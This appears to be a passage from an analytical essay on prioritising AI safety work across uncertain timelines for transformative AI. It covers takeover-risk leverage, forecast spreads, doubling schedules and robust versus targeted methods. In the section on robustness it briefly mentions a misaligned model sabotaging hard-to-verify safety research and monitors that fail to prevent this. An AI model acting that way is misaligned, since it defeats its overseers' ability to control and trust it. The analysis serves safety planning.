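- By the end of 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers would have had twenty more years to learn, but perhaps less influence over whoever was building the systems.

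In each scenario, the value of reducing takeover risk is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. To estimate how good that future would be, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the chance of avoiding several other failures. These include extreme concentration of power (defined as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources), catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, leaving power with people whose values are not good enough, and failing to reflect or bargain well about what to do with the future. Multiplying these chances gives a rough value for each scenario.

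| Estimate by | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's, which the two summarise as 30–50%. Their estimates of how good the 2027 future would be differ almost fivefold, but that difference cancels out when each compares two dates. The biggest factor lowering the 2027 value is the risk of extreme power concentration, and for 2045 it is the greater influence of authoritarian governments. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, though this doesn't affect her comparison of 2027 with 2035.

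Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by up to about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good there. This compares only leverage and leaves out each scenario's probability. A correction of that size would lower Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.5, although his scenarios cover different dates. Different assumptions about total work or the chance of success change the figure more.

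Forethought gives different advice to different people. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once should probably focus on shorter timelines if they work on preventing takeover. Skilled people would be scarce on those timelines because there would be little time to train others. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. With more time, they can fund new organisations and may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers that people can safely control.

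Growth is part of the case for later funding. The authors estimate that the effective altruism community, whose members fund and staff much AI safety work, has historically grown 10–25% a year. If that continued for the eight years between the first two scenarios, the community's resources would grow to between two and six times their present size. Early work or money can then be useful mainly because it helps produce more later, as in the growing-field model.

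Forethought tentatively suggests that people who want to improve the future, assuming humans avoid a takeover, focus on scenarios like 2045. Their work matters only if there is no takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines. It is unsure, though, whether they could improve the future more or less in those scenarios.

MacAskill and Taylor have little confidence in their numbers. They describe several inputs as "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest with a slightly different model, or by repeating the exercise on another day. They initially expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but became less sure after considering China's growing influence. They think the main lesson is the conceptual one that leverage depends on the value of success as well as the chance of success.

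### Greenblatt's case for early scenarios

In a comment under *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees with Ord that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He argues that early scenarios offer more leverage because fewer people are working on the problem now and because it is easier to design something useful for a world that has changed little. He adds that people may think more clearly about concrete, familiar circumstances than remote ones. He also considers short timelines riskier, and so thinks most kinds of work can achieve more in them.

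The argument from risk depends on how likely failure already is. On the logistic curve, raising the chance of failure from 10% to 50% makes the same improvement in the odds almost three times as valuable. Raising it from 50% to 95% makes that improvement worth a fifth as much. Greenblatt acknowledges that this argument is sensitive to his views on risk. Forethought also expects takeover to be more likely on short timelines, but notes that current models learn a great deal about human values from human text, and that whatever replaces them might be harder to make safe.

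Safety researchers' access to the people building AI is another reason to give early scenarios extra weight. Many of these researchers work at or with today's leading companies, so Forethought expects those companies to be more likely to adopt their methods if the decisive developments come soon. They may have much less influence if a government project or a company in another country takes the lead later. For a training method that only a developer can apply, this access could matter more than how many other people are studying the problem.

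Greenblatt also gives early scenarios a higher probability than Ord does. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If "early" means the next five years, early and late scenarios are then equally likely, and any extra leverage gives the early ones more weight. Ord's figure is 20% for transformative AI, a somewhat different threshold. At that probability, work on early scenarios would need to achieve four times as much as work on later ones to get equal weight.

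The 2015 medians imply a leverage advantage of 15 (1.5 for relevance times 10 for total work), which would easily meet Ord's requirement. But if the chance of success is 5% in the early scenario and 50% in the later one, the advantage falls to slightly under 3, which is too low to meet it. Someone who accepts Ord's forecast and the 2015 medians would therefore still have to judge whether early scenarios are merely dangerous or close to hopeless.

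The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that much of the work people do should aim at improving the future rather than preventing takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. If both claims are true, the case for concentrating on early scenarios weakens. He currently rejects both, but says he is very uncertain.

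## Does a wider spread of candidate dates raise or lower the premium on early results?

Greater uncertainty about when the decisive moment will come can raise or lower the premium on early results, depending on the result. The moment might come very soon, which is a reason to hurry. But any single month is also less likely to be the decisive one, which makes a month's delay less harmful.

If a result has its full value v as soon as it arrives, the premium in a given month is v times the chance that the decisive moment falls in that month. Those chances add up to 1 over all months, so the premiums add up to v however wide the spread is. A wider spread only moves the premium from some months to others. Whether it raises the premium on a particular result depends first on when the result is due. It also depends on how the result matures, how the candidate dates combine into a deadline, how much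 other work the deadline leaves time for, and whether the hazard rate is itself uncertain.

The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named forecast. Premiums are in *points*, meaning percentage points of v per month saved.

### Widening a forecast without moving it

To isolate the effect of spread, we must widen a forecast without making it earlier or later on average. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, call such a change a *mean-preserving spread*. It moves some probability from the centre of the distribution to both tails without changing the mean. They prove that this is equivalent to adding random noise that averages zero whatever the original value was, and to making a change that every risk-averse person would dislike.

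A larger variance is a weaker condition than a mean-preserving spread. Two forecasts can have the same mean and different variances without either being a mean-preserving spread of the other, and some risk-averse people may then prefer the one with the larger variance.

Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) simplify the definition so that the probability changes at only three points, which suits the running example. Shifting half of B's probability of 0.4 to A and C, while keeping the mean date at 33.6 months, raises A's probability from 0.3 to 0.425, lowers B's to 0.2 and raises C's to 0.375. Moving a result from month 33 to month 27, just ahead of B, now gains 0.2v instead of 0.4v. Moving one from month 15 to month 9, ahead of A, gains 0.425v instead of 0.3v. The wider spread therefore halves the value of finishing six months early in the first project and raises it by more than 40% in the second.

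### Close to the expected date or far from it

Suppose a single deadline follows a normal distribution with a mean of 36 months. Increasing the standard deviation from 6 months to 18 lowers the premium on a result due in month 36 from 6.6 points to 2.2, but raises the premium on a result due in month 54 from 0.07 points to 1.3.

Under the narrow forecast, a team due to finish in month 54 has a 0.1% chance of being in time, and saving a month hardly changes that. Under the wide forecast, the team has a 16% chance, and a month gained or lost has a real chance of deciding whether the result arrives in time. Because the curve is symmetrical, the premium on saving a month is the same for a team due in month 18. That team is almost certain to be in time under the narrow forecast but has a 16% chance of being late under the wide one. A wider spread therefore makes an early result less valuable and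 a late one more valuable, while giving both teams more reason to hurry.

The sign changes where the two curves cross, about 9.4 months either side of the mean. If the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, the distance d from the mean to the crossing satisfies

d² = 2 ln(σ₂/σ₁) × σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

For a very small widening, d is one standard deviation. It grows as the forecast gets wider, so the premium on a result can rise with one widening and fall with the next. Increasing the standard deviation from 18 months to 24 puts the crossing 20.6 months from the mean, and the premium at month 54 falls back from 1.34 points to 1.25.

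Uncertainty about a team's own finishing date has the same effect, because the premium depends on the gap between that date and the deadline. Suppose the two dates are independent, with a standard deviation of 6 months for the deadline and 8 months for the finishing date. The variances add, so the gap has a standard deviation of 10 months, and a result expected in month 36 has a premium of 4.0 points instead of 6.6. For teams that predict their own progress poorly, a one-month push is therefore worth less near the expected deadline and more well before it.

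Published forecasts are much wider than any of these. *Broad Timelines* cites a 2023 collection by the research group Epoch AI in which every forecast of transformative AI had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. In the same paper, Ord divides Kokotajlo's current forecast by American presidential terms. For the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the forecast gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. If a result's decisive moment were the arrival of such AI, the premium would average about 0.8 points a month until January 2029, 0.7 during the next term and 0.3 during the one after.

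Ord's own forecast is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. It implies an average premium of 0.3 to 0.4 points a month at every stage of the next twelve years. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the same median but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. On a forecast like this, saving a month isn't worth much, but it is worth about as much for a project due in 2034 as for one due in 2028.

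These forecasts are also skewed, with an early peak and a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's peaks in 2028, although his median is 2030. The premium is highest at the peak, which can come well before the mean. For example, a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the date follows a bell curve, has a median of 22 months and a peak at month 8 if its mean is 36 months and the logarithm's standard deviation is 1. The premium is then 3.0 points at month 8 and 1.0 at month 36. Widening a forecast of this shape while holding the mean fixed moves much of the probability earlier, which raises the premium on results due within the first year.

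### Results that are still maturing

On the maturing curve, where a result gains value with its lead time L, an extra month of lead is worth v × exp(−L/12) / 12. With a certain lead of 24 months, that is 1.13 points. If the lead is instead equally likely to be 12 or 36 months, the extra month is worth 3.07 points at 12 months and 0.41 at 36. The average is 1.74 points, 54% more than with the certain lead.

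The average rises because the value of another month falls steeply at first and then levels off. Such a curve is *convex*, meaning that the average of its heights at two points exceeds its height halfway between them. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball 1989) takes the general rule from a later paper by Rothschild and Stiglitz. If the benefit of doing slightly more of something is a convex function of an uncertain quantity, making that quantity more variable raises the best amount to do.

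Kimball applies the rule to people who save because they are unsure of their future income. Savings are most useful in a bad year, and the extra benefit then outweighs the reduced benefit in a good year, so uncertainty makes people save more. For a safety team, finishing early corresponds to saving, and a short lead corresponds to a bad year.

Disliking uncertainty is not enough to produce this behaviour. Kimball distinguishes *risk aversion*, how much a person dislikes uncertainty, from *prudence*, how strongly uncertainty makes the person prepare. Suppose a result matures over 48 months, and a lead of L months yields a fraction 2(L/48) − (L/48)² of its full value v. Replacing a certain lead of 24 months with an even chance of 12 or 36 lowers the expected value from 0.75v to 0.69v, so the team is risk-averse and prefers the certain lead. But it is not prudent, because the value of another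 month falls linearly as the lead grows, and the uncertainty leaves the premium unchanged at 2.1 points.

Kimball also measures the strength of the effect as the certain loss that would change behaviour as much as the uncertainty does. On the original maturing curve, that loss is 5.2 months, so the team should hurry as if it had a certain lead of 18.8 months instead of 24. For small risks, Kimball approximates the loss as half the variance times the measure of prudence, which is 1/12 per month for this curve. The approximation gives 6 months here, which is slightly too high because the risk is large.

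The argument works only if the result arrives before the deadline in every scenario. With possible leads of 6 or 42 months, the premium is 2.35 times what it would be with a certain lead of 24 months. If the spread widens so that the deadline comes either 6 months before the result or 54 months after it, the premium falls to 4% of its level with the certain lead. Saving a month still leaves the result too late in the first case and adds almost no value in the second.

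A normal distribution makes the change gradual. For a result that comes, on average, 24 months before its deadline, the premium is 1.13 points with no spread, 1.28 with a standard deviation of 6 months and 1.56 with one of 12. It then falls to 1.51 at 18 months and 1.32 at 24, as more of the possible deadlines come before the result. Prudence is therefore a reason for a team with a comfortable lead to hurry when its forecast becomes moderately less certain, but it is a poor guide for a team that may already be too late.

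### When the earliest candidate closes the window

The discussion so far has assumed that the deadline's mean stays fixed. Under the earliest-closes rule, keeping each candidate's mean fixed is not enough to ensure this. If either of two events can close the window, a wider spread makes each more likely to come early, and when one does, a late date for the other can't offset it because the window has already closed.

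For two independent candidates with the same normal distribution, the expected date of the earlier one is

mean − (standard deviation) / √π

If two independent candidate dates each have a mean of 36 months, the expected deadline is 32.6 months when their standard deviation is 6 months and 25.8 months when it is 18. Adding a third independent candidate would bring the expected deadline forward to 30.9 and 20.8 months, respectively. Under the one-decides rule, the expected date would stay at 36 months in every case.

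The chance that the window is still open at month 24 shifts in the same way, falling from 96% to 56% as the standard deviation rises from 6 to 18. *The Maximum and Minimum of Two IID Random Variables* (2015), a University of Regina course handout, shows that the earlier of two dates falls after a given month only if both do, so independent candidates' chances of falling after that month multiply. With two candidates, the premium is v × 2 × f(t) × S(t), where f and S are for a single candidate.

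| Result due in | One candidate, deviation 6 | One candidate, deviation 18 | Earlier of two, deviation 6 | Earlier of two, deviation 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | 0.07 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 2.3 |
| Month 36 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Month 54 | 0.07 | 1.3 | below 0.001 | 0.4 |

Widening the forecast raises the premium equally at months 18 and 54 when there is one candidate event, but mostly at month 18 when there are two, because one of the events has probably happened by month 54. In the wide forecast, the premium peaks at 2.7 points around month 27. A team that had planned to finish near month 36 would do better to find a smaller result it can deliver a year sooner.

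This depends heavily on the candidate dates being independent. *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables* (Nadarajah and Kotz, 2008) collects exact formulas for correlated variables. With a standard deviation of 18 months and a correlation of 0.5 between the two dates, the expected earliest date is 28.8 months. With perfect correlation, it is 36 months, however wide the forecasts are.

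The effect of a wider spread therefore depends on whether the candidate dates share the same source of uncertainty. If nobody knows how fast AI in general will advance, all the candidates may come early or late together, and the expected deadline hardly moves. Uncertainty about one event, such as when a particular legislature will act, brings the expected deadline forward. A planner can't tell from the widths of two forecasts how much of the spread is shared, and treating it all as independent would overstate the urgency.

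### When an early deadline leaves less time for other people's work

Under the 1/r rule, leverage falls as r, the total work done before the deadline, rises. If r grows in proportion to the months available, leverage is a convex function of the deadline, so a wider spread of dates around the same average raises expected leverage. A certain deadline of 36 months gives 1/36, or 0.028. An even chance of 18 or 54 months has the same average deadline but gives the average of 1/18 and 1/54, or 0.037. Work finished now is therefore worth a third more under the wider forecast.

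Suppose the same piece of work is ready only at month 24. If the deadline is certain to be month 36, the delay doesn't reduce its value. Under the wider forecast, there is a one-half chance that the deadline is month 18 and the work is too late. Its expected value is then half of 1/54, a quarter of what it would be if the work were ready now. The loss is more than half because the work would have achieved three times as much with the month-18 deadline as with the later one.

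The extra third depends heavily on the assumption behind the 1/r rule that returns diminish logarithmically. Cotton-Barratt warns that the results of his own models do too. The following table repeats the comparison under other assumptions about returns. The last row uses the S-shaped curve that gave a 5% chance of success for a 12-month deadline and 50% for a 60-month one.

| How leverage depends on the deadline | Value of work finished now, compared with a certain 36 months | Share of that value lost by finishing at month 24 |
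|---|---|---|
| 1/r, no past work | 33% higher | 75% |
| 1/r, five years of past work at the same rate | 4% higher | 59% |
| 1/√r, no past work | 12% higher | 63% |
| No effect, as in the growing-field model | The same | 50% |
| S-shaped curve, no past work | 15% lower | 52% |

The gain nearly disappears if five years of work have already been done. On the S-shaped curve, the wider forecast makes work less valuable. An 18-month deadline leaves a 10% chance of success, compared with 28% at 36 months, and one more researcher raises that 10% only slightly. The later deadline has a 45% chance, but by then other people have done more of the work.

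Delaying the result to month 24 loses substantial value in every row, because even with no difference in leverage, the result has an even chance of missing its deadline. Speed therefore matters even without scarcity, though scarcity can raise the expected loss from a half to three-quarters. But a wider forecast doesn't make every speedup worthwhile. Moving a result from month 40 to month 30 preserves its full value if the deadline is certain to be month 36, but gains nothing if the deadline is either month 18 or month 54.

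### When nobody knows the hazard rate

A forecaster may think of the decisive moment as having a constant but unknown chance of happening each month. Suppose this hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a month. The average, 3%, is the correct hazard rate for today but not for any later date.

The correct method is to average the two survival chances:

S(t) = ½ × exp(−0.01t) + ½ × exp(−0.05t)

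The hazard rate implied by this curve starts at 3% a month and falls to 2.1% by month 24, 1.3% by month 60 and 1.0% by month 120. If five years pass without the decisive moment, the true rate is probably the low one, because a rate of 5% a month would usually have produced the moment by then. The chance that the rate is 5% will have dropped from one half to about 8%.

Economists have the same problem with interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considers how to value the distant benefits of environmental projects, such as limiting climate change, when future interest rates are unknown. He argues for averaging the discount factors (the present value of a future dollar in each scenario) rather than the rates. Scenarios with high rates add almost nothing to this average in the far future, so the effective rate declines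 towards the lowest possible one. If the rate in each scenario is constant, the effective rate declines at a speed equal to the variance of the rates, with each scenario weighted by its share of the average discount factor. Here the variance is initially 0.0004, so the hazard initially falls by 0.04 percentage points a month.

In biology, *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) applies the idea to rewards that may disappear before anyone collects them. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin) gives the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows might eat them first. The longer the berries survive, the lower the bird's estimate of the risk should be. A safety team can learn from survival in this way only if it would notice the decisive moment. But the premium as seen from today depends only on the team's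 present beliefs, so the team can calculate it even if it wouldn't notice that moment.

Comparing the uncertain hazard with a certain 3% changes the mean date as well as the spread. With a certain 3% hazard, the decisive moment comes after 33 months on average. With an even chance of 1% or 5%, it comes after 60 months on average, the midpoint of 100 and 20. To isolate the effect of spread, the uncertain hazard has to be compared with a certain hazard of 1.67%, which also gives a mean of 60 months.

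| Result due in | Hazard of 1% or 5% | Certain 3%, mean date 33 months | Certain 1.67%, mean date 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Month 12 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Month 24 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Month 60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Month 120 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Compared with a hazard known to be 3%, an uncertain hazard lowers the premium on every result due in roughly the next 80 months and raises it after that. If the mean date is held fixed instead, uncertainty raises the premium for about the first 25 months, lowers it until about month 180, and then raises it again. For a project due next year, uncertainty therefore lowers the premium in the first comparison but raises it in the second.

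The effect depends on the planner's previous method. A planner who has been averaging two colleagues' hazard rates should average their survival curves instead, and will usually find that hurrying is worth somewhat less than before. One who has been using a single rate that matches the average of the colleagues' expected dates will find, after the same switch, that hurrying a near-term result is worth more. The spread may also shrink as evidence comes in, which gives some teams a reason to wait before they commit themselves.

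Holding the mean fixed isn't always possible, because some forecasts have an infinite mean. The review *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a case from Sozou's work in which the hazard rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so low rates are the most likely. The survival chance is then exactly 1/(1 + kt). If k is 3% a month, the decisive moment is as likely as not to come within 33 months, yet its average date is infinite because hazard rates close to zero make very late dates likely enough. Anyone with such a forecast has to compare the premiums month by month.

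### When spread raises the premium and when it lowers it

The figures in the table belong to the examples above, and other forecasts would put the boundaries elsewhere.

| What matters | More spread raises the premium | More spread lowers the premium |
|---|---|---|
| When the result is due | More than about 9 months before or after the mean deadline | Within about 9 months of the mean deadline |
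| How it matures | The result beats every likely deadline, and each extra month of lead adds less than the one before, by shrinking amounts | Many of the added early deadlines come before the result does |
| Whether the earliest candidate decides | Candidates vary independently, and the result is due before about month 25 or after about month 41 | The result is due between those months |
| How much other work the deadline allows | Early deadlines have more leverage, and finishing sooner lets the result beat them | The added early deadlines come too soon to beat or leave little chance of success |
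| Uncertain hazard, same mean date | The result is due within about 25 months, or after about month 180 | The result is due between those months |
| Uncertain hazard, same average hazard | The result is due after about month 80 | The result is due before then |

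## When does work that helps at every candidate moment beat work aimed at one?

A safety team often has to choose between a general method, which would help at whichever candidate moment proves decisive, and a specialised one, which would help more at a single moment. In the running example, a tool for reading a model's aims might be useful at A, B and C, while a test designed for B might catch twice as much there but be useless elsewhere. The better choice depends on how much more the specialised method achieves and on which candidate moments are still ahead when the work is finished.

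Let g be the effect of the robust work in any scenario, and s the effect of the specific work in its target scenario, both before adjusting for leverage. If both are ready in month t, before the target event, the specific work is worth s times the target's scenario weight. The robust work is worth g times the combined weight of every candidate that falls after month t. The robust work is therefore better when

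g / s > w / W(t)

Here w is the target's scenario weight and W(t) is the total weight that the work can still reach. The *break-even rule* is that robust work is worth more than specific work when the ratio of its effect to the specific work's effect exceeds w/W(t), the target's share of the reachable weight.

Suppose leverage is equal at every moment, so that scenario weights are probabilities. For work ready in month 9, the best single target is B, which has a weight of 0.4, so robust work is better if it has more than 40% of the effect of work aimed at B. By month 18, A has passed and B's share is 0.4 / 0.7, which raises the threshold to 57%. By month 40, only C is left, so the threshold is 100% and being general is no longer an advantage.

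Unequal leverage changes these thresholds. The table uses the scenario weights calculated earlier for a field with no past work, with the strongest specific target in brackets.

| Work ready in | Equal leverage | Logarithmic returns | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | 0.40 (B) | 0.58 (A) | 0.48 (B) |
| Month 18 | 0.57 (B) | 0.73 (B) | 0.65 (B) |
| Month 40 | 1 (C) | 1 (C) | 1 (C) |

The threshold of 1 at month 40 assumes that the list of candidates is complete. Suppose the team reserves 20% of the probability for an event after month 40 that it hasn't thought of, and scales down the other probabilities in proportion. With equal leverage, C then has 0.24 of the remaining 0.44, and the threshold drops to 0.55. The lower threshold assumes that the robust work would help at an event nobody has foreseen, which is hard to check.

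General methods may also take longer to develop. If a method for B is ready in month 27 and a general one in month 33, the method for B is worth 0.4s and the general one 0.3g. To be worth as much, the general method would have to be a third more effective than the specialised one is on its own target.

### What counts as robust

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments build technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. They expect these to remain useful even if the technology changes, because none depends on a particular design. By contrast, strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs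 makes sense only if it isn't.

Few technical methods help equally at every candidate moment. Shah and colleagues note that their two lines of defence differ in how much they help when AI systems start to align their own successors. If training has successfully aligned a model, the model will try to do that work well. Monitoring and access limits can stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best, and it could sabotage research that is hard to verify. So monitoring may achieve much more against a model trying to take control than after AI systems have taken over safety research. To value a method like this, a planner should multiply its effect in each reachable scenario by that scenario's weight and add up the results, instead of using a single g.

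### Releasing results in stages

A slow general project can recover some of its value by releasing a rough version early. Suppose the method due in month 33 has a rough version ready in month 9 that is half as effective. The rough version is in time for A and B, and the full one is in time for C, so together they are worth 0.5g × 0.7 + g × 0.3 = 0.65g. The project then beats the specialised method for B if g is more than 62% of s, down from 133% without the early release.

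Computer scientists have studied how to schedule such versions when the deadline is unknown. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) defines a *contract algorithm* as one that must be given its running time in advance and may return a meaningless answer if stopped early. An *interruptible algorithm* can give a useful answer whenever it stops. Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, for longer each time, makes it interruptible, and doubling the length of each run gives the best guarantee.

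Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 months, one after another, so they finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 months. The worst time for a deadline is just before a run finishes. Just before the 31-month mark, the program has spent almost 16 months on an unfinished run and 7 on the short early ones, and its best answer comes from the 8-month run. Those 8 months are slightly more than a quarter of the elapsed time. If the runs keep doubling, the longest finished run will also account for more than a quarter of the elapsed time at every later date.

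If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the elapsed time can be up to *a*² / (*a* − 1) times the longest finished run. This maximum ratio is 4 if run lengths double, and 4.5 if they triple or grow by half. No schedule can guarantee a ratio below 4. Under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve 4, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

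Russell and Subramanian use the same construction, which they credit to earlier work by Russell and Zilberstein. They take the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, and run them in order. They show that, whenever the deadline falls, this sequence running on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as a program designed for that deadline.

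Without the faster machine, the sequence can do worse than one designed for a known forecast. In the example with three procedures and a deadline somewhere in the next ten seconds, the sequence designed for that forecast was worth 0.25. A sequence that prepares for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds instead uses the best choice for each: nothing for 1 second, the 2-second procedure for 2 seconds and again for 4, and the 7-second procedure, whose answer is worth 0.7, for 8. At ordinary speed these procedures finish after 2, 4 and 11 seconds, so the last is always too late and the sequence is worth only 0.16. At four times the speed it is worth 0.55. At ordinary speed, then, preparing for every possible deadline loses about a third of the value in this example, and a team with a forecast it trusts would do better to use it.

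A forecast can improve a doubling schedule without weakening its worst-case guarantee. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) keep the doubling but adjust the run lengths to suit the forecast. For any probability distribution over deadlines, some such schedule gives a finished run with an expected length of at least about 36% of the expected deadline, and still guarantees one of at least a quarter of the elapsed time whenever the deadline falls. If the forecast is instead a list of three possible dates, the best schedule guarantees a finished run of at least 31% of the elapsed time at each date.

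The running example does better than that. The table compares two doubling schedules, each of which begins with a few very short runs.

| Decisive moment | Longest finished run if runs end just before months 12, 24 and 48 | Longest finished run if runs end just before months 15, 30 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A, month 12 | 6 months | 3.75 months |
| B, month 30 | 12 months | 15 months |
| C, month 60 | 24 months | 30 months |
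| Average | 13.8 months | 16.1 months |

The schedule timed for B and C has the higher average, but it depends on runs finishing on time. If the run due just before month 30 slips by a few weeks and B is decisive, the team has only the result of a 7.5-month run. Angelopoulos and Kamali warn that a schedule designed around one predicted date can fall back to the worst case if the prediction is off by any amount. They suggest aiming to finish early. With a 20% margin, the longest run completed by the predicted date is 40% of the elapsed time instead of 50%, but it will still be finished if the deadline comes up to 20% early.

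A research team can follow the same pattern by publishing something usable after a month, a better version after three, and so on. The factor of four doesn't carry over exactly. Researchers should lose less, because they can build on what they learned last time, while a computer starts each run from scratch. But they also have to document and test each release, which takes time away from the next version.

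The guarantee also covers only when the work helps, not how good it is. If returns are logarithmic and the problem would take somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years to solve, a quarter of the effort means two fewer doublings, which lowers the chance of success by about 20 percentage points. But a quarter of the effort may achieve nothing if the work is useless until it is complete, as with a method that hasn't finished a long programme of tests, a proof with a missing step, or a statute that no legislature has passed.

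A doubling schedule also doesn't tell a team when to stop. Russell and Subramanian let their program stop when it receives a signal at the deadline. When there is no deadline but the answer steadily loses value with delay, they have to set a target for its quality. A safety team needs a similar standard to decide when another version isn't worth the time.

### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

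Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind want "anytime" safety measures, which a developer could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. The term has a related but different meaning in computer science, where an anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone stops it.

The argument starts from disagreement among forecasts. In one forecast the paper cites, the researcher Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040 in two years. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The paper concludes that a wide range of dates is plausible, including some before the end of this decade. A developer therefore needs safety measures in case transformative AI arrives early, and measures that fit its current way of building models are the most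 likely to be ready.

This leaves out slower research. Shah and colleagues give as examples agent foundations (the theory of systems that pursue goals), the science of deep learning (why training produces the models it does), and formal methods (using mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification). They think this research is worth funding because it could eventually provide more safety, but they don't include it in a developer's main plan.

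In the running example, a quick method ready in month 9 is in time for every candidate moment, while a foundational result ready in month 40 is in time only for moments that carry 0.3 of the weight. With equal leverage, the foundational result would have to be about 3.3 times as effective to be worth as much. That is a high bar, but some foundational results might meet it, since a proof that a system is safe could be worth far more than a monitor that usually works.

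Shah and colleagues also assume that developers will keep building AI mainly by scaling up computing power and data, with learning and search as the central techniques. They defend this assumption only up to about 2030. If progress from scaling stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the dangers it addresses. If a new way of building AI replaces scaling, many of their plans will no longer fit. Their approach is therefore robust to when powerful AI arrives, as long as it is the kind of AI they expect.

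### Does work for short timelines carry over to long ones?

In his comment under *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt says he expects work focused on short timelines to "transfer pretty well" to longer ones without doing much harm there. He thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones. If he is right, some work that looks aimed at one moment also helps somewhat at others.

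Suppose work aimed at A is ready before month 12 and keeps a fraction k of its effect if B or C is decisive. With equal leverage, it is worth s × (0.3 + 0.7k). Work aimed at B and ready between months 12 and 30 is worth s × (0.4 + 0.3k) if the same fraction carries over to C. The work aimed at A is therefore worth more when k is above 0.25. At k = 0.5, it is worth 0.65s, so fully robust work ready by the same date would need 65% of the targeted work's full effect to match it, rather than 40%.

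Part of the asymmetry Greenblatt describes follows from timing alone. Work aimed at an early event has to be finished early, so it will already exist if the decisive moment comes late, whereas work aimed at a late event may not be finished in time to help with an early one.

There is also some reason to think the content carries over. Sarma and colleagues argue that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones, though they base this on general experience rather than cases from AI safety. Shah and colleagues expect their approach to adapt as models change. For instance, a reasoning model could serve as a middle layer of monitoring between automatic checks and human auditors. As AI systems become able to use tools, developers would put more effort into controlling access to those tools.

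The case against is strongest for techniques that depend on how today's models work. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is less than ten years old. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord cites this to suggest how different the technology of 2035 might be, and advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to the present. A tool that traces how information moves through a transformer might be useless on a different design, and a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only if models keep reasoning in words.

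How well safeguards work can also depend on who builds AI. Shah and colleagues mostly assume that dangerous abilities will appear in frontier models from a few central developers. If those abilities came instead from combining several easily copied components, someone could rebuild any component without its safeguards, and restricting access to the original would achieve little.

Work aimed at short timelines can also do harm if timelines turn out to be long. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature or badly designed regulation could favour large companies over start-ups and hinder defensive uses of AI. Ord worries that if years pass without the changes that safety advocates warned of, people will stop taking them seriously. A reader who replied to Greenblatt argues that AI companies use the possibility that advanced AI will arrive early to justify pushing the technology forward. Another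 reader answers that the companies exist to build such systems and would do so whatever reasons they gave.

The reverse has happened at least once, with work that took a decade to mature now helping anyone who expects a decisive moment in the next few years. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord that he was trying to found a field called AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments are eager for their help. But a field founded today wouldn't have a decade to mature if the moment came in 2028, so the example doesn't refute Greenblatt's claim about the choice people face now.

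His claim is plausible for evaluation skills, security and general monitoring, but much weaker for techniques that depend on one architecture and for political arrangements with today's leading companies. So a planner should estimate k separately for each project.

### Choosing when the probabilities are doubtful

The break-even rule needs scenario weights, and some readers will distrust any probabilities used to set them. One alternative is the *max-min* rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods in climate economics, says the max-min rule is often too conservative.

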